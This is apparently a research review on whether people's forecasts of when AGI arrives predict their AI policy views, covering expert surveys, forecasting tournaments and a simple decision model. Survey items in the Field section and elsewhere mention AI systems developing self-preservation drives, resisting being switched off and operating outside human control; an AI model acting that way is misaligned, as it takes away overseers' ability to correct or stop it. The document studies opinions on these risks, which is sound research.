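# Do beliefs about AI timelines predict policy preferences among experts and the public?

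## What are AI timelines, and how could they shape policy views?

An AI timeline is a person's forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. Most public debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work. Published forecasts for AGI range from the next year or two to the next century. The same people also disagree about whether governments should write safety rules, halt the most advanced projects, pay to speed them up, or stay out. A person who expects AGI in three years won't necessarily want more government action than one who expects it in forty. Surveys, forecasting tournaments and experiments can test whether timelines predict policy views, but only where it is clear which date and which policy a person has in mind.

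### Expected dates and desired dates

Some forecasters define AGI much more demandingly than others. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They also distinguish between three events that people often conflate. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then spreads into widely used products, and later measurably changes productivity, labour markets or national security. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. After American factories adopted electric power, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across the sector. Sarma and colleagues warn against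 assuming such a long lag for AI, since software can reach users almost immediately.

Forecasts tend to be earlier when the milestone is narrower. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has a median of mid 2028 for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In February 2026, Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, showed a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) were given a much more demanding definition of AGI. The system had to be commercially available, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly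 non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Their median was 2050, assuming such a system arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Because the definitions differ, someone who says 2033 and someone who says 2050 may have similar expectations about the technology.

A single year is also a poor summary of what a forecaster believes. The philosopher Toby Ord argues this in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, using Kokotajlo as an example. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's median for AI powerful enough to double the rate of scientific progress is 2038, but he gives about a one-in-five chance that it will arrive in the next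 five years. For policy, the probability that such AI arrives during the period a law could affect matters more than the median, and people whose medians are a decade apart can give similar estimates of that probability.

A desired timeline is the date at which a person wants AI to reach a given level. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts "when we should build AGI", with four possible answers: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers in 2023 what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. Someone can expect AGI in 2029 and want it never to be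 built, so these answers can't be used as forecasts. They are much closer to policy preferences.

### The policies in dispute

Regulation lets development continue under conditions, such as having outside testers examine a model before release. A pause temporarily halts work on the most advanced systems, and a ban halts it with no end date. Acceleration covers public spending on AI and lifting restrictions, such as energy rules that slow data centre construction. Help for workers includes unemployment insurance, retraining, and benefits that follow a person from job to job.

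People can combine cautious and enthusiastic views on AI policy. Someone can want both public money for AI research and strict testing, or oppose any pause but still want generous help for people who lose their jobs. Survey results therefore depend a good deal on how the questions are worded. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for slowing AI and support for banning it on separate scales, each the average of three statements that people rate from 1 to 7. The scale for slowing covers public campaigns and government regulation. The scale for banning covers AGI smarter than humans, data centres big enough to train it, and sentience in robots or AIs. The sentience item has little to do with timelines, since a person might oppose creating machines that can suffer whether they were five years away or fifty.

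### Correlation, cause and share explained

Suppose a survey finds that people who expect AGI by 2030 support a pause more often than people who expect it after 2050. Knowing someone's timeline would then help predict their view on a pause, but the timeline may not have caused that view. Both may come from a common source. For example, people who work on AI safety read the same arguments and talk to the same colleagues, and may pick up both short timelines and a preference for strict rules from them. The preference may even come first. In the Forethought essay, Ord fears that many government ministers, once an expert explains how wide the range of credible dates is, will simply believe whichever date they like. Researchers can test whether timelines affect policy views by changing the date that a randomly chosen half of their subjects expect, then comparing the two halves' policy views.

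Timelines can affect policy views and still explain little of the disagreement over policy, because the share they explain also depends on how much forecasts vary. For example, each year by which a person's forecast moves closer might raise support for a pause by 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, where support has a standard deviation (its typical spread around the average) of 1.5 points. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 years, timelines then account for (0.05 × 20 ÷ 1.5)², or about 44%, of the variation in support. If the standard deviation is only 4 years, they account for about 2%, although the causal effect is the same. Sarma and colleagues report that the gap between optimistic and pessimistic projections has narrowed. As forecasts converge, timelines will explain less of the disagreement over policy, even if they matter as much to each person as before.

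### A simple decision model

A small calculation shows how a timeline enters a policy judgement and what else enters with it. A person supports a policy when

P × L × r > C

where P is the chance that advanced AI arrives within the period the policy covers, L is the loss if nobody does anything, r is the share of that loss the policy would avert, and C is the policy's cost. L and C can be in any unit, provided it is the same one. Take two people who agree that the loss would be 100 and the cost 5.

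| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that advanced AI arrives in the period (P) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Share of the loss the policy averts (r) | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Expected benefit (P × 100 × r) | 3 | 8 |
| Cost (C) | 5 | 5 |
| Position | opposes | supports |
| P needed for support | above 1 (impossible) | above 0.125 |

Anna has the shorter timeline but opposes the rule. She might think that AGI is close and that the rule would be full of loopholes. Ben doubts that AGI will arrive in the period but thinks the rule would work.

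As the bottom row shows, even if Anna became certain that AGI would arrive in the period, the expected benefit would be only 5, which does not exceed the cost. Evidence about dates therefore cannot change her mind, but evidence about the rule could, because at r = 0.1 her expected benefit would be 6, which exceeds the cost. Forecasting researchers call a question a crux for someone if its answer would change that person's view. The rule's effectiveness is a crux for Anna, but the date is not. For Ben, the date is a crux only if something could push his probability below one in eight.

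Where people agree on L, r and C, the model predicts that a higher P means more support, as expected. How visible this pattern is depends on the cost. In March 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he had advocated outside testing of models, better government monitoring of the economy, investment in chips and electricity, and stronger security at the leading developers (Clark, 2025, *What if the timelines are correct?*). He called these "no regret" actions, useful whether powerful AI came in 2030 or 2040. If it came by 2027, they would almost certainly not be enough, and he might then want compulsory testing before release, or security so tight that it made life in the labs miserable. He expected to regret these stricter measures if the date proved wrong.

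If L = 100 and r = 0.1, a policy that costs 1 wins the support of anyone whose P is above 0.1, while a policy that costs 5 needs a P above 0.5. Someone who adopted the Metaculus figure of a 25% chance by 2029 would support the first policy but not the second. A questionnaire made up of low-cost, sensible-sounding measures should therefore show little link with timelines, because nearly everyone's P exceeds the threshold. A link could appear for costlier measures. Sarma and colleagues divide policies in a similar way. They consider technical expertise in government and the capacity to evaluate AI systems worth having on any timeline, but aggressive near-term safety requirements sensible only if timelines are short.

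A very large L has the same flattening effect. If L is 100,000, as it might be for someone who fears human extinction, Anna's weak rule is worth having at any P above 0.001. 80,000 Hours makes a similar argument intuitively, saying that if 30% of experts thought an aeroplane would explode, nobody would wait for a consensus before acting. Sarma and colleagues object that this reasoning makes almost any precaution look justified. They point to downsides that are easy to overlook because they are spread out and come late, such as compliance burdens that favour large firms over small ones and research that nobody ever starts. In the model these belong in C, and people who take them seriously will want a much higher P before supporting a rule. The model also assumes that people weigh gains and losses by their probability, which many do not.

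### Why a near date can point either way

So far, the date has affected only P. In practice, it also changes what a policy can achieve and what it costs, and these effects can work in opposite directions.

Short timelines can make people favour acting early. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that several participants in a discussion of AGI risk took shortening forecasts as a reason for early, precautionary planning. But a short timeline can also make restraint seem riskier. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise, run six times by RAND staff, in which a simulated National Security Advisor led a discussion and participants recommended a course of action for the US president. Participants learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, and then that a leading American company said it had already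 reached AGI and wanted government support. Those who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American work or hindering China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Because this was a facilitated role-play, it cannot show how common either response is among officials, but it does show how the same short timeline can lead people to favour acceleration or restraint, depending on which danger worries them most.

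Short timelines can also make legislation look pointless. Enhanced unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislative and administrative work, and Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. Someone who expects legislation to come too late has a high P and a low r, like Anna. They may give up on Congress and focus on the companies, and in a survey they would look like an opponent of regulation.

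A belief that AGI is far off can also support different policy views. One response is that it is too early to regulate. In a 2023 interview reported by Gizmodo, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, likened regulating AI at that stage to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, the legal scholar Martin Skladany describes a general dilemma in which lawmakers who act too soon may discourage discovery, and those who wait may find the harm well under way. The other response is that there is time to regulate properly. Training experts, building a regulator and negotiating a treaty are all slow, so someone who expects AGI in 2045 may think them far more worthwhile than someone who expects it in 2028.

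Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) weighs these effects by comparing how much good the same effort would do if AI research became fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each date is. An early date leaves more risk to remove and fewer people working to remove it, while a later date gives money, researchers and understanding time to build up. On its estimates, work to prevent AI systems from seizing power achieves most if the date is two to ten years away, and work to improve the future in other respects achieves most if it is more than ten years away. The note describes itself as rough, and its figures rest on judgement, but they suggest that r may rise and then fall as the date gets further away. A correlation handles that pattern badly. Suppose support for a law is low among people who expect AGI in two years and think the law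 hopeless, high among people who expect it in ten, and low again among people who expect it in fifty and think the law premature. The correlation between date and support can then be close to zero, even though the date matters to everyone.

The policy meaning of "short" and "long" timelines has changed. Ord, drawing on an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, recalls that before ChatGPT a short timeline meant ten to twenty years, and people who held one argued for starting work at once because preparation is slow. Those who held long timelines saw no sign of AGI within thirty years and thought the work was premature. Now many people who count as holding long timelines expect human-level AI in ten to twenty years. Some people therefore treat a fifteen-year forecast, which used to be an argument for urgency, as an argument for calm. Comparisons across surveys need the forecast year itself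 rather than the label.

### Reading a correlation

A correlation ranges from −1 to 1. Its square, the explained variance, is the share of the differences in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other can account for. A correlation of 0.2 between timelines and support for a pause would explain 4% of the differences in support. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 56 in 100 people with earlier-than-average timelines would show above-average support, compared with 50 if timelines and support were unrelated.

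For comparison, GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, gives a correlation of 0.69 between how good or bad people expected the results of high-level machine intelligence to be and how far they supported developing it. The square of 0.69 is about 0.48, so these expectations accounted for nearly half of the variation in support. On the same assumption, about 74 in 100 people with above-average expectations would show above-average support. Zhang and Dafoe asked about dates separately. The median respondent saw a 54% chance of such machines within ten years, but respondents were divided on developing them, with 31% in support, 27% opposed and most of the rest neutral.

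Noise in survey answers makes correlations look smaller than they are. A question's reliability is the share of the spread in its answers that reflects real differences between people rather than guesswork, misreading or mood. The observed correlation between two questions is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.4, and the timeline question has a reliability of 0.5 and the policy question 0.7, the observed correlation is 0.4 × √0.35, or about 0.24. Explained variance falls from 16% to under 6%.

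A reliability of 0.5 for timelines is an assumption, but not an extreme one. Grace and colleagues got a median of 17 or 34 years from the same survey of researchers, depending on how they phrased the question. Asking the same people a question twice gives another rough measure of reliability. In mid 2025 and again about nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) to rate, on a ten-level scale, how large AI's impact would be by 2040. About three quarters stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. Some of that movement is learning in a year of fast progress, but part of it is probably noise, because people with access to the same news moved in opposite directions. The question was about impact rather than dates, so this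 is only indirect evidence about timelines.

Researchers can reduce measurement noise by averaging several questions. If one policy item has a reliability of 0.5, the average of three equally reliable items has a reliability of 0.75, which is a reason to use three-statement scales like those in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. Its scale for slowing AI also includes a reversed item, on opposition to regulation that slows AI, which helps identify people who tend to agree with any statement. This habit is a more serious problem than noise because it can create a false correlation. General pessimism about AI could do the same if it led people both to predict that advanced AI will arrive early and to support a ban.

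Unreliable answers don't justify treating a weak result as a strong one. With the same reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a true one of about 0.08, which still explains less than 1% of the differences. The larger risk is in comparing predictors. Suppose timelines and perceived danger both have a true correlation of 0.4 with support for regulation, but a survey measures danger with a reliability of 0.8 and timelines with 0.5. Danger will then appear to explain about 9% of the differences in support, and timelines less than 6%, only because the survey measures danger more reliably.

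## Do experts who expect advanced AI sooner want stricter rules?

Several surveys have asked experts when they expect advanced AI and what governments should do about it, or similar questions. None of the surveys described below comes with a published correlation between an expert's forecast date and the same expert's view on regulation or a pause. The closest result is a weak correlation between forecast dates and risk estimates among 59 leaders in AI safety. The rest of the evidence is indirect, and some of it concerns when respondents want advanced AI rather than when they expect it.

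### What Field's survey measured

Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 responded (about 10%). Most of those emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 100 were PhD students. Most of the safety researchers came from a single programme, the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the work. Field defined AGI as AI better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

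Respondents also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had a language model extract the main objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with AI experts, then reworded the top nine to make the statements. The table gives shortened versions, with the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each professional group.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
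|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
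| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry professionals gave similar answers, but safety researchers differed sharply from both on whether the risks are overstated and whether people can simply switch a bad system off. Asked when AGI should be built, most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided.

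Safety researchers made up about 9% of respondents. There were almost certainly only seven of them, because all their average scores are multiples of one seventh (1.86 is 13 ÷ 7, and 4.71 is 33 ÷ 7). The same arithmetic gives 55 academics and 14 people in industry. If two of the safety researchers had each answered two points higher on a statement, the group's average would have risen by more than half a point.

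Field sorts the beliefs into two clusters. The "AI as controllable tool" cluster includes the views that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that the risks are overstated and that an off switch will always work. People who held these views tended to want AGI soon or as fast as possible, and knew less of the AI safety literature. The "AI as uncontrollable agent" cluster includes the views that advanced AIs will develop drives to preserve themselves and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field identified the clusters from a network of correlations between pairs of answers, so an individual respondent could easily hold some views from each.

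The preferred date for AGI fits this pattern. Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave the off-switch statement an average of 3.4, and those who never wanted it built gave it 1.8. Field describes the link between preferred date and views on the seriousness of the risk as one of the strongest in the data. Field calls these answers "timeline preferences" and sometimes just "timelines", but did not ask anyone for a forecast, so the result does not show that people who expect AGI soon are less worried.

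The statement closest to a forecast is that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. It asks about both timing and worry, so two people who expect AGI in the same year could answer it differently. Field reports that the answers correlate highly with other beliefs, but presents nearly all the coefficients as charts. The five statements Field picked out for having the strongest correlations include neither this one nor the statement that existing paradigms can produce AGI, which is arguably a better clue to a short timeline because it leaves worry out.

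The group averages allow a rough check of whether timelines drive concern. Safety researchers were the least likely to think AGI too distant to worry about and the least likely to think the risks overstated, as one would expect if timelines did drive concern. Industry professionals did not fit this pattern: they were slightly less inclined than academics to call AGI too distant, but more inclined to call the risks overstated. Even if the two answers were unrelated within each group, the differences between the three groups would produce a correlation of about 0.11, nearly all of it due to the seven safety researchers. A modest correlation in the full sample could therefore partly reflect who works in AI safety.

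Field's explanation is that sceptics don't know the arguments. About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. People more familiar with the idea were less likely to think the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23, accounting for about 5% of the variation). The gap was larger for "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew the term, 15% thought people could always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. These figures fit Field's explanation, but they would look the same if people who were already worried went on to read the literature.

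Field also tested whether arguments change minds by giving each respondent one of four passages at random. One was by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, on the difficulty of making AI pursue human aims. Another was Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which deals mainly with other technologies. The third, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, describes a vivid near-future scenario. The baseline was a WIRED article about AI that mentions neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and readers of very different passages reacted similarly.

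Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only large shifts. It also wasn't designed to test timelines. Aschenbrenner's passage comes closest to doing so because it presents the danger as near, but it also differs from the others in author, tone and subject. Some respondents distrusted forecasting from trend lines altogether, and one objected that the passage's arguments "extrapolate naively from a graph".

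### Machine learning authors, 2016 to 2023

Katja Grace of the research organisation AI Impacts has led four surveys of people who publish at the leading AI conferences, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, but the surveys are still the largest of machine learning researchers to cover both AI timelines and priorities.

Grace and colleagues asked for the date of human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. In 2023 the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116,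 though the two dates ought to be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

Grace and colleagues don't know what accounts for the 69-year gap. They point out that only the first group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that the second group had just forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Thinking about specific jobs first may have made full automation seem further off. An analysis of how these dates relate to policy views has to compare people who answered the same wording. If it pooled the 1,714 people who forecast tasks with the 774 who forecast occupations, many would appear to have short or long timelines only because of which question they got.

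On policy, the researchers asked about the preferred pace of progress and the priority of safety research. In 2023, 5% of respondents preferred "much slower" progress, 16% preferred "much faster", and the rest chose something in between. Seventy percent said society should give safety research more priority than it currently did.

Since the surveys used nearly identical questions each time, they show whether opinion moved when forecasts did.

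| Survey | 50% chance AI can do every task | 50% chance AI can do every occupation | Want more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 49% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 68% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 70% |

From 2016 to 2022, support for more safety research rose by 19 points, while the forecast date for tasks hardly changed and the date for occupations became later. In the next year, those dates moved 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, but support rose by only 2 points, well within sampling error. Over the same year, the average probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, fell from 14% to 9%. If shorter timelines were the main reason researchers worry about AI, that probability should have risen.

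That comparison is limited because it covers only three surveys, whose samples contained different people. The safety question also measured priority relative to the current level. If society was already doing more safety research by 2023, the share could have stayed at 70% even though respondents wanted a larger total amount. Respondents who want more research also may not want binding rules.

In *FAQ* (2025), Grace notes that respondents who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others and also gave a higher median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment. This is consistent with short timelines raising concern, but regions differ in many other ways that could explain it.

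The same page covers whether worried researchers were more likely to respond. The 2023 invitation went to around 20,000 people, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and got a 15% response. About 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave the same median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment as the whole sample, 5%. This bias is therefore a smaller problem here than in Field's survey, where the safety researchers came mostly from one fellowship.

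The main results do not relate each respondent's timeline forecast to the same person's views on the pace of AI progress or on safety research. Anyone could make this comparison, because Grace and colleagues have put the anonymised answers online, and AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey with open-source code in December 2024. Respondents received questions at random, so roughly 820 people should have given both a timeline forecast for tasks and a view on safety research. Half would have named years for fixed probabilities, and half probabilities for fixed years. Each group of about 410 people is large enough to detect a correlation of 0.1, which would explain only 1% of the variation in views.

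The newer 2024 wave of the survey could also help. Grace wrote in October 2025 that its results were "coming soon". The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel has more recent expert timelines, updated in spring 2026.

### Leaders in AI safety

In February 2026, people due to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey about timelines, risk and where their community should put its resources. Of these, 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. The survey defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers used it. The definition included physical jobs, and several respondents said they would have given earlier dates if it hadn't.

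The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 and a 25% chance by 2030. The median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with individual estimates from 5% to 95%. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher probabilities of disaster. The correlation between year and risk was −0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from about −0.48 to just above zero.

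The narrow range of forecasts probably lowered the correlation. Half the dates fell between 2031 and 2036, which implies a standard deviation of about four years. Machine learning authors' forecasts differ by decades, and the correlation among them could be stronger or absent.

Respondents also rated whether their community should put more or less effort into each kind of risk, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They most favoured more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state (average +0.78). The average for takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, was −0.14. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for this problem, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer.

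This survey comes closer than any other expert survey covered here to showing that people's own forecasts are linked to what they want done. The simple decision model, in which the chance of AI arriving in the relevant period drives support for action, would predict such a link. But respondents were asked how a community of researchers and funders should spend its effort, not what governments should require. The question was also ambiguous about the budget. Respondents who imagined a growing budget could favor more of everything, while those who imagined a fixed one had to favor less of something. A low score for work on misaligned AI may mean only that the respondent thought it already received enough.

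The question did not include a pause as an option. One respondent said they would have added a slowdown or moratorium as a separate category and rated it "much more". When asked to choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, the group most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth of fourteen. So a group with short timelines and high risk estimates wanted more effort on institutions. But the organisers had invited people who already took existential risk seriously, so the results can't show whether short timelines were the reason.

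### Experts asked about rules

The national security community provides a better test, because researchers have asked its members both when they expect advanced AI and what they think of actual government policy. In *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 Americans who work on security or technology policy, 87% of them current or former government employees. The team works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and at the Forecasting Research Institute. The project was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The team recruited respondents through professional networks and surveyed them between 30 April and 15 July 2026.

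Respondents forecast when "AGI-like" systems, with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, would emerge. The median forecast was 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035. Asked to choose between speed of development and safety, 38% preferred a balance, 32% leaned towards or strongly prioritised safety, and 29% leaned towards or strongly prioritised speed.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report the answers to each question separately, so their results can't show whether experts who expect AGI by 2035 favour putting safety ahead of speed more often than those who expect it later. The totals do set limits. If every expert who favoured safety expected AGI by 2035, about 40% of the experts with those early dates would favour safety. If as many safety supporters as possible expected AGI later, the figure would be about 15%. Either way, most experts who expect AGI by 2035 want a balance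 or more speed.

The dates were noisy. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AGI, and 17 of the 111 put them in an impossible order, such as a 10% date later than the 50% date. Another two had apparently reversed the labels. The team kept the middle date for the 17 and dropped the other two from its analysis of uncertainty. Since people who work on policy had trouble with the format, a weak correlation between their dates and anything else would be unsurprising.

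Some policies had so much support that timelines could explain little of the difference in views. About 96% said a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said AI should not autonomously control the systems that command nuclear forces. There was more disagreement about rules that would give up more military capability. About 70% backed a ban on autonomous military action, and 56% backed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that act without human authorisation. On arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons, 61% were in favour, 10% were against and 17% were uncertain, while most of the rest gave conditional support. Any link with timelines is more likely to show up in views on these more contested rules.

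Respondents also disagreed widely about danger, even though they broadly agreed on dates. The middle half gave probabilities from 15% to 75% that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. One respondent rejected the link between forecasts and policy, writing "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy" (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability).

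Interviews with AI researchers suggest why experts with similar expectations disagree about rules. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25, from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere, in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Most described a similar path, in which AI gets better at coding, then does parts of research projects, and eventually runs whole projects without people. They disagreed about how soon this would happen, and academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

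Almost all 25 interviewees favoured transparency measures, but they were split over regulatory "red lines", which Field and colleagues defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed. Shared alarm about the risk therefore didn't produce agreement on a strict rule. Some interviewees argued that certain remedies could be worse than the problem, an objection that would apply whether advanced AI arrived in 2028 or 2045. The study can't separate the effect of timelines from that of employer or outlook. With 25 people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance.

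## Do forecasting tournaments trace disagreement about AI risk to timelines?

Forecasting tournaments ask the same people for probabilities on many related questions, so the results can show whether people who disagree about the danger of AI also disagree about timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute has run the main projects of this kind. Their results suggest that differences in timelines explain part of the disagreement about danger, and that how much they explain depends on the milestone being forecast.

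### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people answered questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Many of its 172 questions were about threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Roughly half the participants were superforecasters and half were experts in a relevant field. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while the institute's 2025 posts on X list 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

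*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Experts were more worried than superforecasters about every extinction risk in the tournament, but the gap was much larger for AI. Although the organisers rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

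The experts also had shorter timelines for at least one milestone. They expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, while superforecasters expected it in 2035. This fits the idea that short timelines cause concern, but a five-year difference is too small to explain an eightfold gap in extinction risk. If the danger began at that milestone and was the same in every later year, experts would count 70 dangerous years before 2100 and superforecasters 65, which would make the experts' estimate about 8% higher. The rest of the gap must come from something else, such as how dangerous each group thinks advanced AI would be once it existed. The two groups often agreed on other short-term questions about AI.

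### Whose forecasts came true

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The institute's follow-up report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

AI was an exception. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, and experts had given 24.6%. The site also says superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. AI reached that level in 2025, five years before the experts' median date and ten years before the superforecasters'.

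Both groups therefore underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. That is a reason to give their 2022 timelines less weight, but it is weaker evidence against their risk estimates, because an AI winning a maths medal doesn't show whether an advanced AI would pursue dangerous goals or whether governments could contain it.

### Eight weeks of structured argument

In April and May 2023, to find out why the two sides disagreed, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study. *Risk Analysis* later published a version of it as Rosenberg and Karger's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

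The team recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the team expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them. The team defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

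Participants debated on a private forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks. In each call they had to summarise the other person's views before looking for possible cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. After eight weeks, the sceptics' median risk estimate had moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the policy response to AI, at a time when GPT-4 had just come out and politicians were starting to pay attention.

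Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. In a final survey, each side listed the best arguments for the other side's position, and the lists closely matched the other side's own. But the team had chosen people with extreme views, so the size of the gap doesn't show how far experts in general disagree.

### How to score a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. The team turned the most promising into 33 questions to be forecast in about ten minutes each and four in about an hour each. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did.

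Take a forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. They give a 25% chance to some event, and say that their risk estimate would rise to 50% if it happened. The other conditional forecast follows from the rules of probability, since the two must average out to 20%:

(0.20 − 0.25 × 0.50) ÷ 0.75 = 0.10

So if the event didn't happen, the estimate would fall to 10%. The next step is to measure how large each change is. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure, because they consider a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. For a new estimate p and an old estimate q, the size of the change is

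p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

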